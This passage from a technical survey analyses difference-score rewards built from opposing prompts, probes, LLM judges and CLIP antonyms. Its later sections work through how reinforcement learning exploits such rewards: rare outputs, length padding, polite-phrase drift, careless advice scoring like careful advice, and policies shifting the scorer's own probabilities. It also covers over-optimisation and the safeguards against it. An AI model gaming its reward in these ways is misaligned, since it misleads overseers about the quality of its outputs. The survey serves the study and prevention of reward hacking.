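where P projects onto the space that these directions span. At α = 1, the reward model no longer responds to anything in that space. The chosen values ran from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models actively penalise what they used to reward.

Averaged over the published results for eight reward models, the good response scored higher in 62% of new pairs with the targeted flaws before the edit and 86% after it. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs mixed with general preference data reached 70%. On flaws that the edit did not target, five models improved and three got slightly worse. On RM-Bench, a separate test, the average rose by 5.3 points, but one model gained 20.7 points and the other seven gained an average of 3.1.

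Part of each direction reflects general style, since the directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction that separates long, elaborate responses from short ones. Removing only this style direction didn't help on average, so the edit does more than correct a preference for that style. Removing only the rest of each direction added 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction added 16.7.

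Liu and colleagues also report that using only the pairs in which the model scored the hacked response above the good one raises the direction's average cosine with the reward head from −0.05 to 0.24. They think this is because such pairs better isolate what the model wrongly rewards. But the positive sign follows from the selection, since the model scores the hacked response higher exactly when w · (h_hacked − h_good) is positive. The improvement on new pairs is better evidence for their view. Liu and colleagues have not yet used an edited model as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training would push a policy toward flaws that the edit missed.

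### Probes trained on labels

A mean difference includes every feature whose average differs between the two sets, even if the feature predicts the trait poorly in individual cases. A probe trained on labels can learn to give such features less weight, but it needs labels and can reproduce their mistakes.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as rewards to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. The probes' labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with a web search. One probe finds factual claims in a response, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim is probably false, the model must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes then rate the retraction or correction, and the reward is this rating multiplied by a judge's scores for clarity and relevance. The method uses no opposing prompts, so it is an alternative to the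 subtraction.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that came from the machinery around the model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in the text make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections fix the claims themselves | 13 |

The trained model made almost as many factual claims per response as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10 points don't come from saying less. Part of the 35 points requires no training, because corrections written by the original model also improved the text that followed them. The final evaluation reused Gemini and the procedure that produced the training labels, so any systematic error in those labels would also affect the measured result. Prasad and colleagues did check samples by hand.

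The probes' main advantage is cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000. Probing Gemma also made better use of its knowledge than asking it did. When Prasad and colleagues drew 256 retractions or corrections for each false claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the claims than choosing by Gemma's own written ratings.

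During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. At the end of training, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations, so Prasad and colleagues could discard the frozen copy.

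## Judges and image scorers given opposite descriptions

Many evaluators output a verdict instead of the probability of a text. A language-model judge outputs "Yes", a choice between two responses or a rating, and an image scorer measures how well a picture fits a description. For these evaluators, the two branches are opposite questions or descriptions applied to the same output.

### Yes minus no

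The simplest score takes one question. A program asks a judge "Is this response harmless?" and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

This gives a graded score, whereas a written verdict would give only "Yes" or "No". However, both probabilities come from the same prompt, so a tendency to answer "Yes" still affects the score. Survey researchers call this tendency in people acquiescence bias.

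Also asking the opposite question, "Is this response harmful?", and subtracting its score cancels the effect of the judge's tendency to agree, as balanced scales do in surveys of people. Suppose the judge's assessment of the response contributes 1.5 in log-odds and its tendency to agree adds 1. The two questions then score 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and half the difference is 1.5.

This fails if the judge answers the second question as though it were the first, because both scores are then 2.5 and the difference is zero. Rubrics that mix wanted qualities with flaws, such as those in the professional benchmark *PRBench* (2025), carry the same risk. The judge prompt in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains over several paragraphs that a negative criterion counts as "met" when the response has the flaw. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids questions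 of the form "don't you agree" because it isn't clear whether "yes" then means agreement. For the reversed question, an antonym is probably safer than a negation.

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the effect of such framing on judges largely underexplored, and much of the evidence comes from ordinary question answering. *FramingQA* (2026) asked nine models each question in plain and negated forms, naming either the right answer or a wrong one. Models with good average accuracy could still have near-zero robustness to the combined changes. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) used numeric comparisons with a known answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a word such as "more" or "less" in the question pulled the models' answers towards it.

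This kind of pull cancels if it is equally strong in both questions, but that isn't guaranteed. In *DeFrame* (2026), Lim, Kim and Whang studied social bias under equivalent wordings such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A". Negative wording distorted answers more on one benchmark and positive wording did on another, and this pattern was fairly stable across models. The gap between wordings was generally smaller in larger models.

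### Swapping the answers or reversing the question

A designer can reverse a judge's comparison of two responses by swapping their order or by asking which one is worse. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) illustrates the swap with a request for two rhymes for "Moon". "Soon, Loon" appears first as Response A and then as Response B, while the task and the criterion stay the same. Asking "Which is worse?" reverses the criterion and keeps the responses in the same positions.

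The two reversals cancel different errors:

| What the judge does | Swapping the order cancels it | Reversing the question cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the first response, whatever the question | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks better of whichever response comes first | Yes | No |
| Names the longer response, whatever the question | No | Yes |
| Thinks better of the longer response | No | No |

If reading a response first makes it seem better, the judge will call it better under one question and won't call it worse under the other. The two verdicts agree, so reversing the question doesn't remove the error. Swapping the order of the responses gives the advantage to the other response, but it doesn't remove a preference for length, because a response's length is the same in either position. Asking both questions in both orders takes four calls and still leaves the last error in the table, which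 is contrast-aligned.

### How much order bias remains

Order bias is still large in 2026, and it varies greatly between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs, the lowest rate of the four, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, the highest. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

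Swapping the order stops such a judge from favouring a position, but often leaves it with no verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four models on passages retrieved for search queries and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Between 24% and 45% of pairs were ties. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable, nearly a third of comparisons were ties. The judges rarely picked the bad passage in both orders, so the swap mostly turned errors into ties.

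Using the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdicts can recover some of the information lost when contradictory verdicts are scored as ties. Suppose response A deserves a log-odds advantage of 1, and the judge adds 2 for whichever response comes first. The log-odds of naming A are 3 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The written verdicts contradict each other, but the average of the two log-odds is 1, which correctly favours A.

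A verdict that changes with the order of the options may also contain real information. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. The models often chose the original in only one order. In those cases, another judge checked the reasons given for the correct choice. Among the more capable models, over 86% of the reasons identified the planted flaw, so most of their correct choices were not lucky guesses.

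Inconsistency also depends on the pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found frequent reversals on questions where a judge's separate scores for the two responses were nearly identical. Forcing a choice in these cases produces a winner without much evidence that either response is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such close comparisons dominate measures of inconsistency but often matter least for ranking models. They matter more when the judge supplies a training reward.

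### Preference for familiar text

*Play Favorites* (2025) cites earlier evidence that judges give higher scores to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text to which the judge itself assigns high probability. This preference depends on the response itself, so swapping the responses doesn't remove it. Reversing the question doesn't remove it either if the judge treats familiarity as quality.

Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. They often study it through *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, but a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that raw comparisons can mix bias with quality. To separate the two, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only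 the excess as self-preference.

If familiarity caused self-preference, judges should not favour their own texts over others that are equally familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour themselves. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was, but changing only the stated author of a text changed its score. A designer can leave the author's name out of the prompt, but the judge still has to read any familiar phrasing in the text.

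### Antonym prompts for photographs

Image scorers usually rely on *CLIP*, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and training placed matching images and captions close together in a shared space. The cosine between an image's vector and a caption's vector measures how well they fit. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, used it to rate photographs without training on human ratings. Fit to the single caption "Good photo." correlated poorly with people's ratings, partly because such words are ambiguous. Their method, CLIP-IQA, adds the antonym "Bad photo." and combines the two cosines s₁ and s₂:

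$$\bar{s} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2).$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so whatever affects both equally cancels.

On KonIQ-10k, a set of photographs with human ratings, CLIP-IQA's ranking had a correlation of 0.695 with the human ranking. That is close to the best older method that needed no training on the task (0.705) but well below the best trained ones (about 0.92). People also agreed with it about 80% of the time on which of two pictures was, for example, happier or more complex. The wording of the pair had a very large effect:

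| Prompt pair | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| "Good photo." / "Bad photo." | 0.695 |
| "High definition photo." / "Low definition photo." | 0.592 |
| "High quality photo." / "Low quality photo." | 0.537 |
| "There is good in the photo." / "There is bad in the photo." | 0.214 |
| "A photo of good." / "A photo of bad." | 0.116 |

The last two pairs are odd English, which may explain some of the drop, but "high quality" is a natural description. The two prompts in each row share a template, so the cancellation ought to work equally well in every row. The direction that remains after subtraction changes from row to row. When Wang and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and used human ratings to adjust only the prompts, the correlation rose to 0.895. CLIP's image vectors evidently contain much more information about quality than the words "good" and "bad" capture.

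A follow-up, *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023), uses separate prompt pairs for sharpness, noise and light to show why an image scores low.

The same subtraction can train an image generator. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, start from the observation that popular reward models have tastes of their own, such as a liking for reddish or purple images. Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice with the same reward model. One prompt adds wanted words to the user's request and the other adds unwanted words, for instance "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". The reward is

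$$r = f(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2),$$

where f(x) is the image's vector and C₁ and C₂ are the vectors of the two prompts. A liking for red that doesn't depend on the prompt cancels.

They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with this reward and, for comparison, with the ordinary reward under the same optimisation method, Direct-Align. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts:

| Measure | Original FLUX | Ordinary reward | SRPO |
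|---|---|---|---|
| Rated excellent for realism | 8.2% | 5.9% | 38.9% |
| Rated excellent overall | 5.3% | 3.9% | 29.4% |
| Score from the reward model used in training | 0.289 | 0.294 | 0.289 |
| GenEval (right objects, colours, positions) | 0.678 | 0.668 | 0.665 |

Training on the ordinary reward raised the reward model's score, but people liked the images less. SRPO left that score unchanged, and people liked the images far more. Both prompts contain the request, so the difference between their scores gives little credit for fulfilling it, but GenEval fell only slightly. SRPO adds the opposing descriptions, subtracts one score from the other, and applies the reward and the penalty at different stages of noise removal, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the subtraction alone.

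### A robot and a neutral baseline

CLIP can also supply rewards to an agent in a simulated world. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, 2023) trained agents to reach goals described in words and found that larger vision-language models gave more accurate rewards. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching a short description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

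Much of that similarity has nothing to do with kneeling, since any picture of the robot partly fits the description. They therefore added a baseline description, "a humanoid robot". If s, g and b are the vectors of the image, goal and baseline, all scaled to length 1, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \big\rVert^2,$$

where proj_L(s) is the point nearest to s on the line L through b and g. At α = 0 this equals the plain cosine s · g. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts:

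$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)^2\,\lVert g-b\rVert^2, \qquad t = \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{\lVert g-b\rVert^2}.$$

Here t is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, and it depends on the image only through s · g − s · b. The full-strength reward is therefore a function of a difference score with a neutral negative prompt. Unlike a plain difference, it peaks at t = 1, so an image that overshot the goal description would get a lower reward. Intermediate values of α usually worked best, probably because the line between two short descriptions does not capture everything relevant.

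The humanoid learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. These runs used α = 0, so they show that CLIP can supply a reward but did not test the baseline. Rocamonde and colleagues tested the baseline separately on kneeling, where it brought the reward closer to human labels of which images showed success, especially with small CLIP models. In a task where a car has to drive up a hill, the baseline also made the reward rise more smoothly towards the top, provided the scene had realistic textures.

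Other choices mattered more than the baseline, which cannot restore information that the image network fails to extract. The robot always learned to kneel with the largest CLIP model and never with the three smaller ones. Giving the simulator more realistic textures raised success from 36% to 91%.

### A clear road and a collision

"Drive safely" is harder to picture than kneeling. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, describe one desired scene, "the road is clear with no car accidents", and one undesired scene, "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The reward from an image s is

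$$R = \alpha \cos(s, l_+) - \beta \cos(s, l_-), \qquad \alpha = \beta = 0.5,$$

where l₊ and l₋ are the vectors of the two descriptions.

A program limits the difference to the range from −0.03 to 0, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by the maximum speed to get a target speed. A difference of −0.01 gives a target of two thirds of the maximum speed, and anything below −0.03 gives a target of zero. The final reward is high if the car drives near the target speed, stays in the centre of its lane, points along the road and doesn't weave.

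Huang and colleagues trained this system in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a town with 20 other cars. They tested it on ten routes and repeated the training three times:

| Descriptions used | Routes finished successfully | Average collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Desired and undesired | 93% | 0.02 |
| Undesired only | 77% | 0.94 |
| Desired only | 75% | 1.47 |

Using both descriptions together worked clearly better than using either one alone, although the test was small, with ten routes and three repetitions. The comparison with earlier CLIP rewards is less informative. Cars trained on the reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, or on LORD, an earlier method that only penalises similarity to an undesired scene, hardly moved and finished no routes. Adding a speed reward to LORD raised its success rate to 67%, so much of VLM-RL's lead probably comes from the sensor data. VLM-RL's cars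 were also safe only in relative terms, since 68% of their episodes at the end of training, which could last up to 3 kilometres, still contained a collision.

Two scenes show the benefit and limits of adding a second description. In a side collision, similarity to the clear-road description hardly fell, perhaps because that description also mentions accidents and CLIP handles "no" poorly. Similarity to the collision description rose sharply, so the difference fell as it should. In another scene, the car left the road. Neither description mentions the edge of the road, so both similarities declined together and the difference stayed almost flat, which meant the penalty had to come from the lane-keeping terms.

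Later work on driving has kept the general approach. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its method with these and argues that a reward without negative goals may favour unsafe scenes that partly match the target. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also builds on rewards from vision-language models.

### Mistakes that both prompts share

The mistake about the car that left the road cancels and leaves no signal, but a factual error that the judge shares with the response does not cancel. Suppose a response names Sydney as Australia's capital and the judge makes the same error. It answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is accurate and "No" when asked whether it is inaccurate. The two verdicts are consistent and the difference is large, so the error passes the check. Opposite questions test only whether the judge is consistent, so they can't detect this kind of error, and swapping the order doesn't help either.

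A different judge might know better, but recent measurements suggest that models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, computed the average correlation ρ between judges' errors and converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The main panel paired five small open models with two styles of prompt, giving ten judges. With a correlation of 0.21, averaging these ten reduces random variation about as much as averaging 3.5 independent judges would. The 3.5 figure doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

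Better judges shared more of their errors. The table shows results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with known preferred responses:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

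GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair barely changed the error correlation among frontier models. If the judges saw each pair in the same order, a shared order bias could explain some of the correlation, and swapping the order would remove that part. Adding small models to the panel made the errors more independent but didn't always improve accuracy. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a safety dataset, where those three were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% against their 68.0%.

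*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss, with nine judges providing about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of their shared errors, although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a specialised decision model, which is a different kind of judge.

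Scores are also biased when a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

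Subtracting one judge's scores from another's can cancel an error that all judges share, which a vote would keep. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies this to judges that favour particular numbers, so their agreement with people changes when the scale is 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5. It scores each possible rating by contrastive decoding, with a second judge as the negative branch, which also weakens correct judgments that the two judges share. Identifying shared errors requires labels from outside the panel, and Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small trusted set before choosing how to combine the verdicts.

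## How training exploits a difference reward

A scorer that misjudges one response in a thousand is good enough to rank a fixed set of responses but can still fail as a training reward. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and the misjudged one may score highest. Errors from prompts, activations or judges can therefore do more damage in training than a test on ordinary outputs would suggest.

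### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the average difference score D(y) = log π₊(y)/π₋(y), with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[D(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{D(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

Let Z be the sum of the denominator over all possible outputs. Dividing the denominator by Z turns it into a probability distribution π*, and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

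$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_+(y)}{\pi_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Each output's reference probability gets multiplied by a power of its ratio. Take two competing outputs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Ratio π₊/π₋ | 3 | 10,000 |
| Difference score | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Weight at β = 2 | 1.04 | 0.1 |

B gets about 85% of A and B's combined probability at β = 1 and 9% at β = 2. Moving all probability to an output with reference probability p incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/p), which for B is 6.9 at β = 1 and 13.8 at β = 2. B's score of 9.2 exceeds the first penalty but not the second. The change is fairly abrupt, with B's share falling below one half at a β of about 1.27. Without a KL penalty, the reference probability has no effect and only the ratio matters.

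B can win without being a good response. Suppose the positive branch gives B a probability of 0.001 and the negative branch gives it 0.0000001. Even a well-instructed model would rarely write B, which wins only because its probability under the negative branch is so much lower. B might be a harmless answer in verse, or one that cites safety guidelines by paragraph number. Models probably estimate such small probabilities poorly, but the outcome depends on the estimate. If the negative branch had given B a probability of 0.0001 instead, the ratio would be 10 and B's share at β = 1 would be about half a percent.

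A test on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably miss B, but training samples far more outputs. With GRPO and groups of eight, B appears in about 0.8% of groups. If the other seven rollouts have equal scores, B's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whether its score is 8 points higher or only 0.1.

### How the reference model changes the result

If the reference model happens to be the same as the positive branch, the best policy is

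$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_+^{\,1+1/\beta}\; \pi_-^{\,-1/\beta},$$

which is the tilted distribution of negative-prompt guidance with a weight of 1/β. Weakening the KL penalty then has the same effect as raising the guidance weight, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to a weight of 10.

If the reference model is the negative branch instead, the formula becomes

$$\log \pi^* = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi_+ + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_- - \log Z.$$

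*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives this for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. At β = 1, the negative branch drops out and the best policy is the positive branch, which produces B only once in a thousand attempts. At lower values, the best policy moves past the positive branch, and with the probabilities above, B's share returns to 85% at β = 0.5.

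*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that moving past the positive branch by an appropriate amount improved distillation in mathematics and programming. In one setting, a student learned from several specialised teachers of its own size and outperformed them all. But *REOPD* (2026) warns that multiplying every log-ratio by the same number can amplify extreme values, and that the right number has to be found separately for each training setup.

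*$D^2$-OPD* (2026) adds that the distance from the teacher depends on both the penalty coefficient β and the scale of the log-ratio. Doubling every difference score has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that was strong enough for one pair of prompts may be too weak for a pair with a sharper contrast.

### Other ways to raise the score

Small gains add up over a long response, so 200 tokens worth 0.05 each (10 in total) outrank one decisive token worth 6. For text sampled from the positive branch, the expected difference at each token is KL(π₊‖π₋), which is never negative. A policy that writes like the positive branch therefore gains on average from every further token, even if the token adds nothing useful. The same reward would teach a policy that writes like the negative branch to be brief, because it loses on average by continuing.

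Length can also affect scorers that read activations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that some activation probes became less reliable as responses grew longer during training.

Another exploit is to avoid a caricature of bad behaviour while keeping its subtler forms. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a heart medicine, and the model can give three replies:

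| Reply | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask your doctor first" | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| "You can stop once you feel better" | −21 | −25 | 4 |
| A gloating villain's speech | −45 | −22 | −23 |

Training quickly removes openly malicious replies. Careless replies are still likely to hurt somebody, but they score as high as careful ones because a model told to be harmful rarely writes either. Once the malicious replies have disappeared from the rollouts, the remaining scores differ only because of small things such as tone, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies those differences. The evidence for this exploit is mostly indirect. In the driving experiments, for example, a negative description of a collision gave almost no signal when the car left the road without colliding with anything.

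A policy can also drift towards a style that correlates with the attribute. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its replies with a polite phrase, and the phrase adds 2 to the score. At β = 0.5, the best policy uses the phrase in 74% of replies. If a more careful answer also adds 2 but appears in only 0.1% of the reference model's replies, the best policy gives it in 5%. The KL penalty for raising a behaviour to a given frequency is larger when the behaviour is rarer in the reference model, so training favours a common habit over an uncommon improvement with the same score.

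Pan and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary distillation between two models. A small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned from one of two teachers by raising the teacher's log-probability of each token relative to its own. One teacher was a polished chat model, and the other was a base model with some reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Teacher | Teacher's math score | Student's score afterwards |
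|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 34.9 | 15.7 |
| Base model trained on mathematics | 32.5 | 20.7 |

The student scored 5.1 before training, so both teachers improved it, but the one that was better at math improved it less. The chat model differed from the student mostly on words such as "The", "If" and "Thus" and on paragraph breaks. The other teacher differed mostly on digits, operators and mathematical terms. Style may not be the whole explanation, since there were only two teachers, but the token lists fit it well.

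Finally, the score can rise without any change in the text. Suppose a reply has a log-probability of −40 under the positive prompt and −46 under the negative one, for a score of 6. If the model being trained computes both values, an update may lower the second to −60, and the same reply then scores 20. The derivation above also no longer applies, because it assumes that D stays fixed.

How strongly training pushes the scorer to change depends on how the score enters training. GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number, so changes to the scorer are side effects of changing the text. These side effects can still reinforce themselves. If training makes a phrase more common, and the model learns it mainly for the positive prompt, the phrase earns a higher score in the next round. In CTRL-RAG, where most of the reward's later growth came from the negative branch, the reward curve alone could not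 have shown whether the responses had changed.

### When true quality falls

*Over-optimisation* begins when further increases in the measured reward no longer improve true quality and may reduce it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models while tracking the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

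The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. Its gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Best-of-n can select outputs like B without any training, since 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including B, and B has a higher measured reward than A.

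In these experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the A and B example, where β controls how far the policy moves but cannot make B a better response.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true reward rises with the measured one at a rate of

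$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Psychologists call this the reliability of the score. If a difference score had a reliability of 0.33, each one-point gain in the score would reflect, on average, a gain of a third of a point in true quality. Training on it would be inefficient but would not lower true quality. Quality would fall only if extreme errors were more common than under normal noise, or if the errors depended systematically on the output, as contrast-aligned errors do.

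*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers reward errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows. A policy can then produce enormous errors so rarely that the KL penalty barely rises, yet its average reward increases a lot, even if true quality does not improve.

Whether a difference score has this problem depends on the reference model. For text sampled from the negative branch, the ratio π₊/π₋ averages exactly 1, so the chance of a score above t is at most e^(−t). A score as high as B's has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in such a sample. This limit doesn't apply to text sampled from the positive branch, and a well-behaved assistant's text is probably closer to that branch.

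How far a policy can safely move also depends on the data behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The prediction fitted the measurements closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. A sensible K therefore grows with log M, and ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of divergence.

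The law assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, apart from random mistakes. Pairs labelled by opposing prompts also contain systematic mistakes, such as a preference for polite openings, so collecting more of these pairs would not make it safe to optimise further against them.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

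Fewer experiments have tested difference rewards themselves. Pan and colleagues tested SDPO, a self-distillation method similar to OPSD. It lowered the average math score from 51.9 to 48.9 on Qwen3-1.7B and from 75.5 to 74.0 on Qwen3-4B. SDPO trains the model to match the positive branch, not to go beyond it, so extrapolation can't explain these losses. The positive branch was apparently a poor target because it writes like a model that already knows the answer.

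The transfer experiment by Feng and colleagues is closer to the classic pattern, because training on longer responses moved the student further in the rewarded direction but left it less accurate.

### Which safeguard closes which exploit

| Safeguard | Exploit it addresses | Tested by removing or replacing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the score | Outputs the negative branch finds nearly impossible | Partly |
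| Plausibility limit | The same | Yes, but in text generation |
| Length correction | Small gains summed over many tokens | Yes |
| One-sided penalty | Earning reward by pushing a penalised score down | No |
| Frozen scorer | Changes in the scorer | No |
| Outside verifier | High scores for wrong answers | Yes |

Bounding the reward limits how much an output can gain from having a tiny probability under the negative prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the reward of a reference response and applies the sigmoid function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. This form was chosen after comparing alternatives on learned reward models. Applied directly to a difference score, the sigmoid gives the probability that a text came from the positive prompt, assuming both prompts were equally likely to be used. That probability is 75% for A and 99.99% for B.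 With these values as rewards, B's lead over A is so small that B's share is only 2% even at β = 0.1.

The bound has to be tight enough to have an effect. DLMA's clamp at 40 would leave B unchanged, because it allows ratios up to about 10 to the power 17. A bound applied before GRPO's normalisation can also have no effect, because when one rollout beats seven equal ones, it gets the same advantage with or without the bound. RLCSD avoids this by bounding its token scores and adding them after normalisation. Pan and colleagues' main ablations don't test the bound. The nearest evidence is that GCPO worked far better when ranks replaced extreme token weights.

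A plausibility limit would exclude B if the reference model gave any token in B too low a probability. In contrastive decoding, removing the limit ruined the text, but that experiment didn't involve training on the difference. The limit also doesn't prevent exploits that use ordinary words, such as polite openings or padding.

Length correction has clearer support, since CTRL-RAG's responses became repetitive without it. But each correction favours something else. Compare the padded response, with a total of 10 over 200 tokens, with a 20-token response that scores 6:

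| Correction | Padded response | Short response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Divide by the square root of length | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| Divide by length | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Dividing by length also rewards cutting everything except the decisive words. Dividing by the square root of length can still reward padding if there is enough of it. At 0.05 per token, the padded response scores higher than the short one beyond about 720 tokens.

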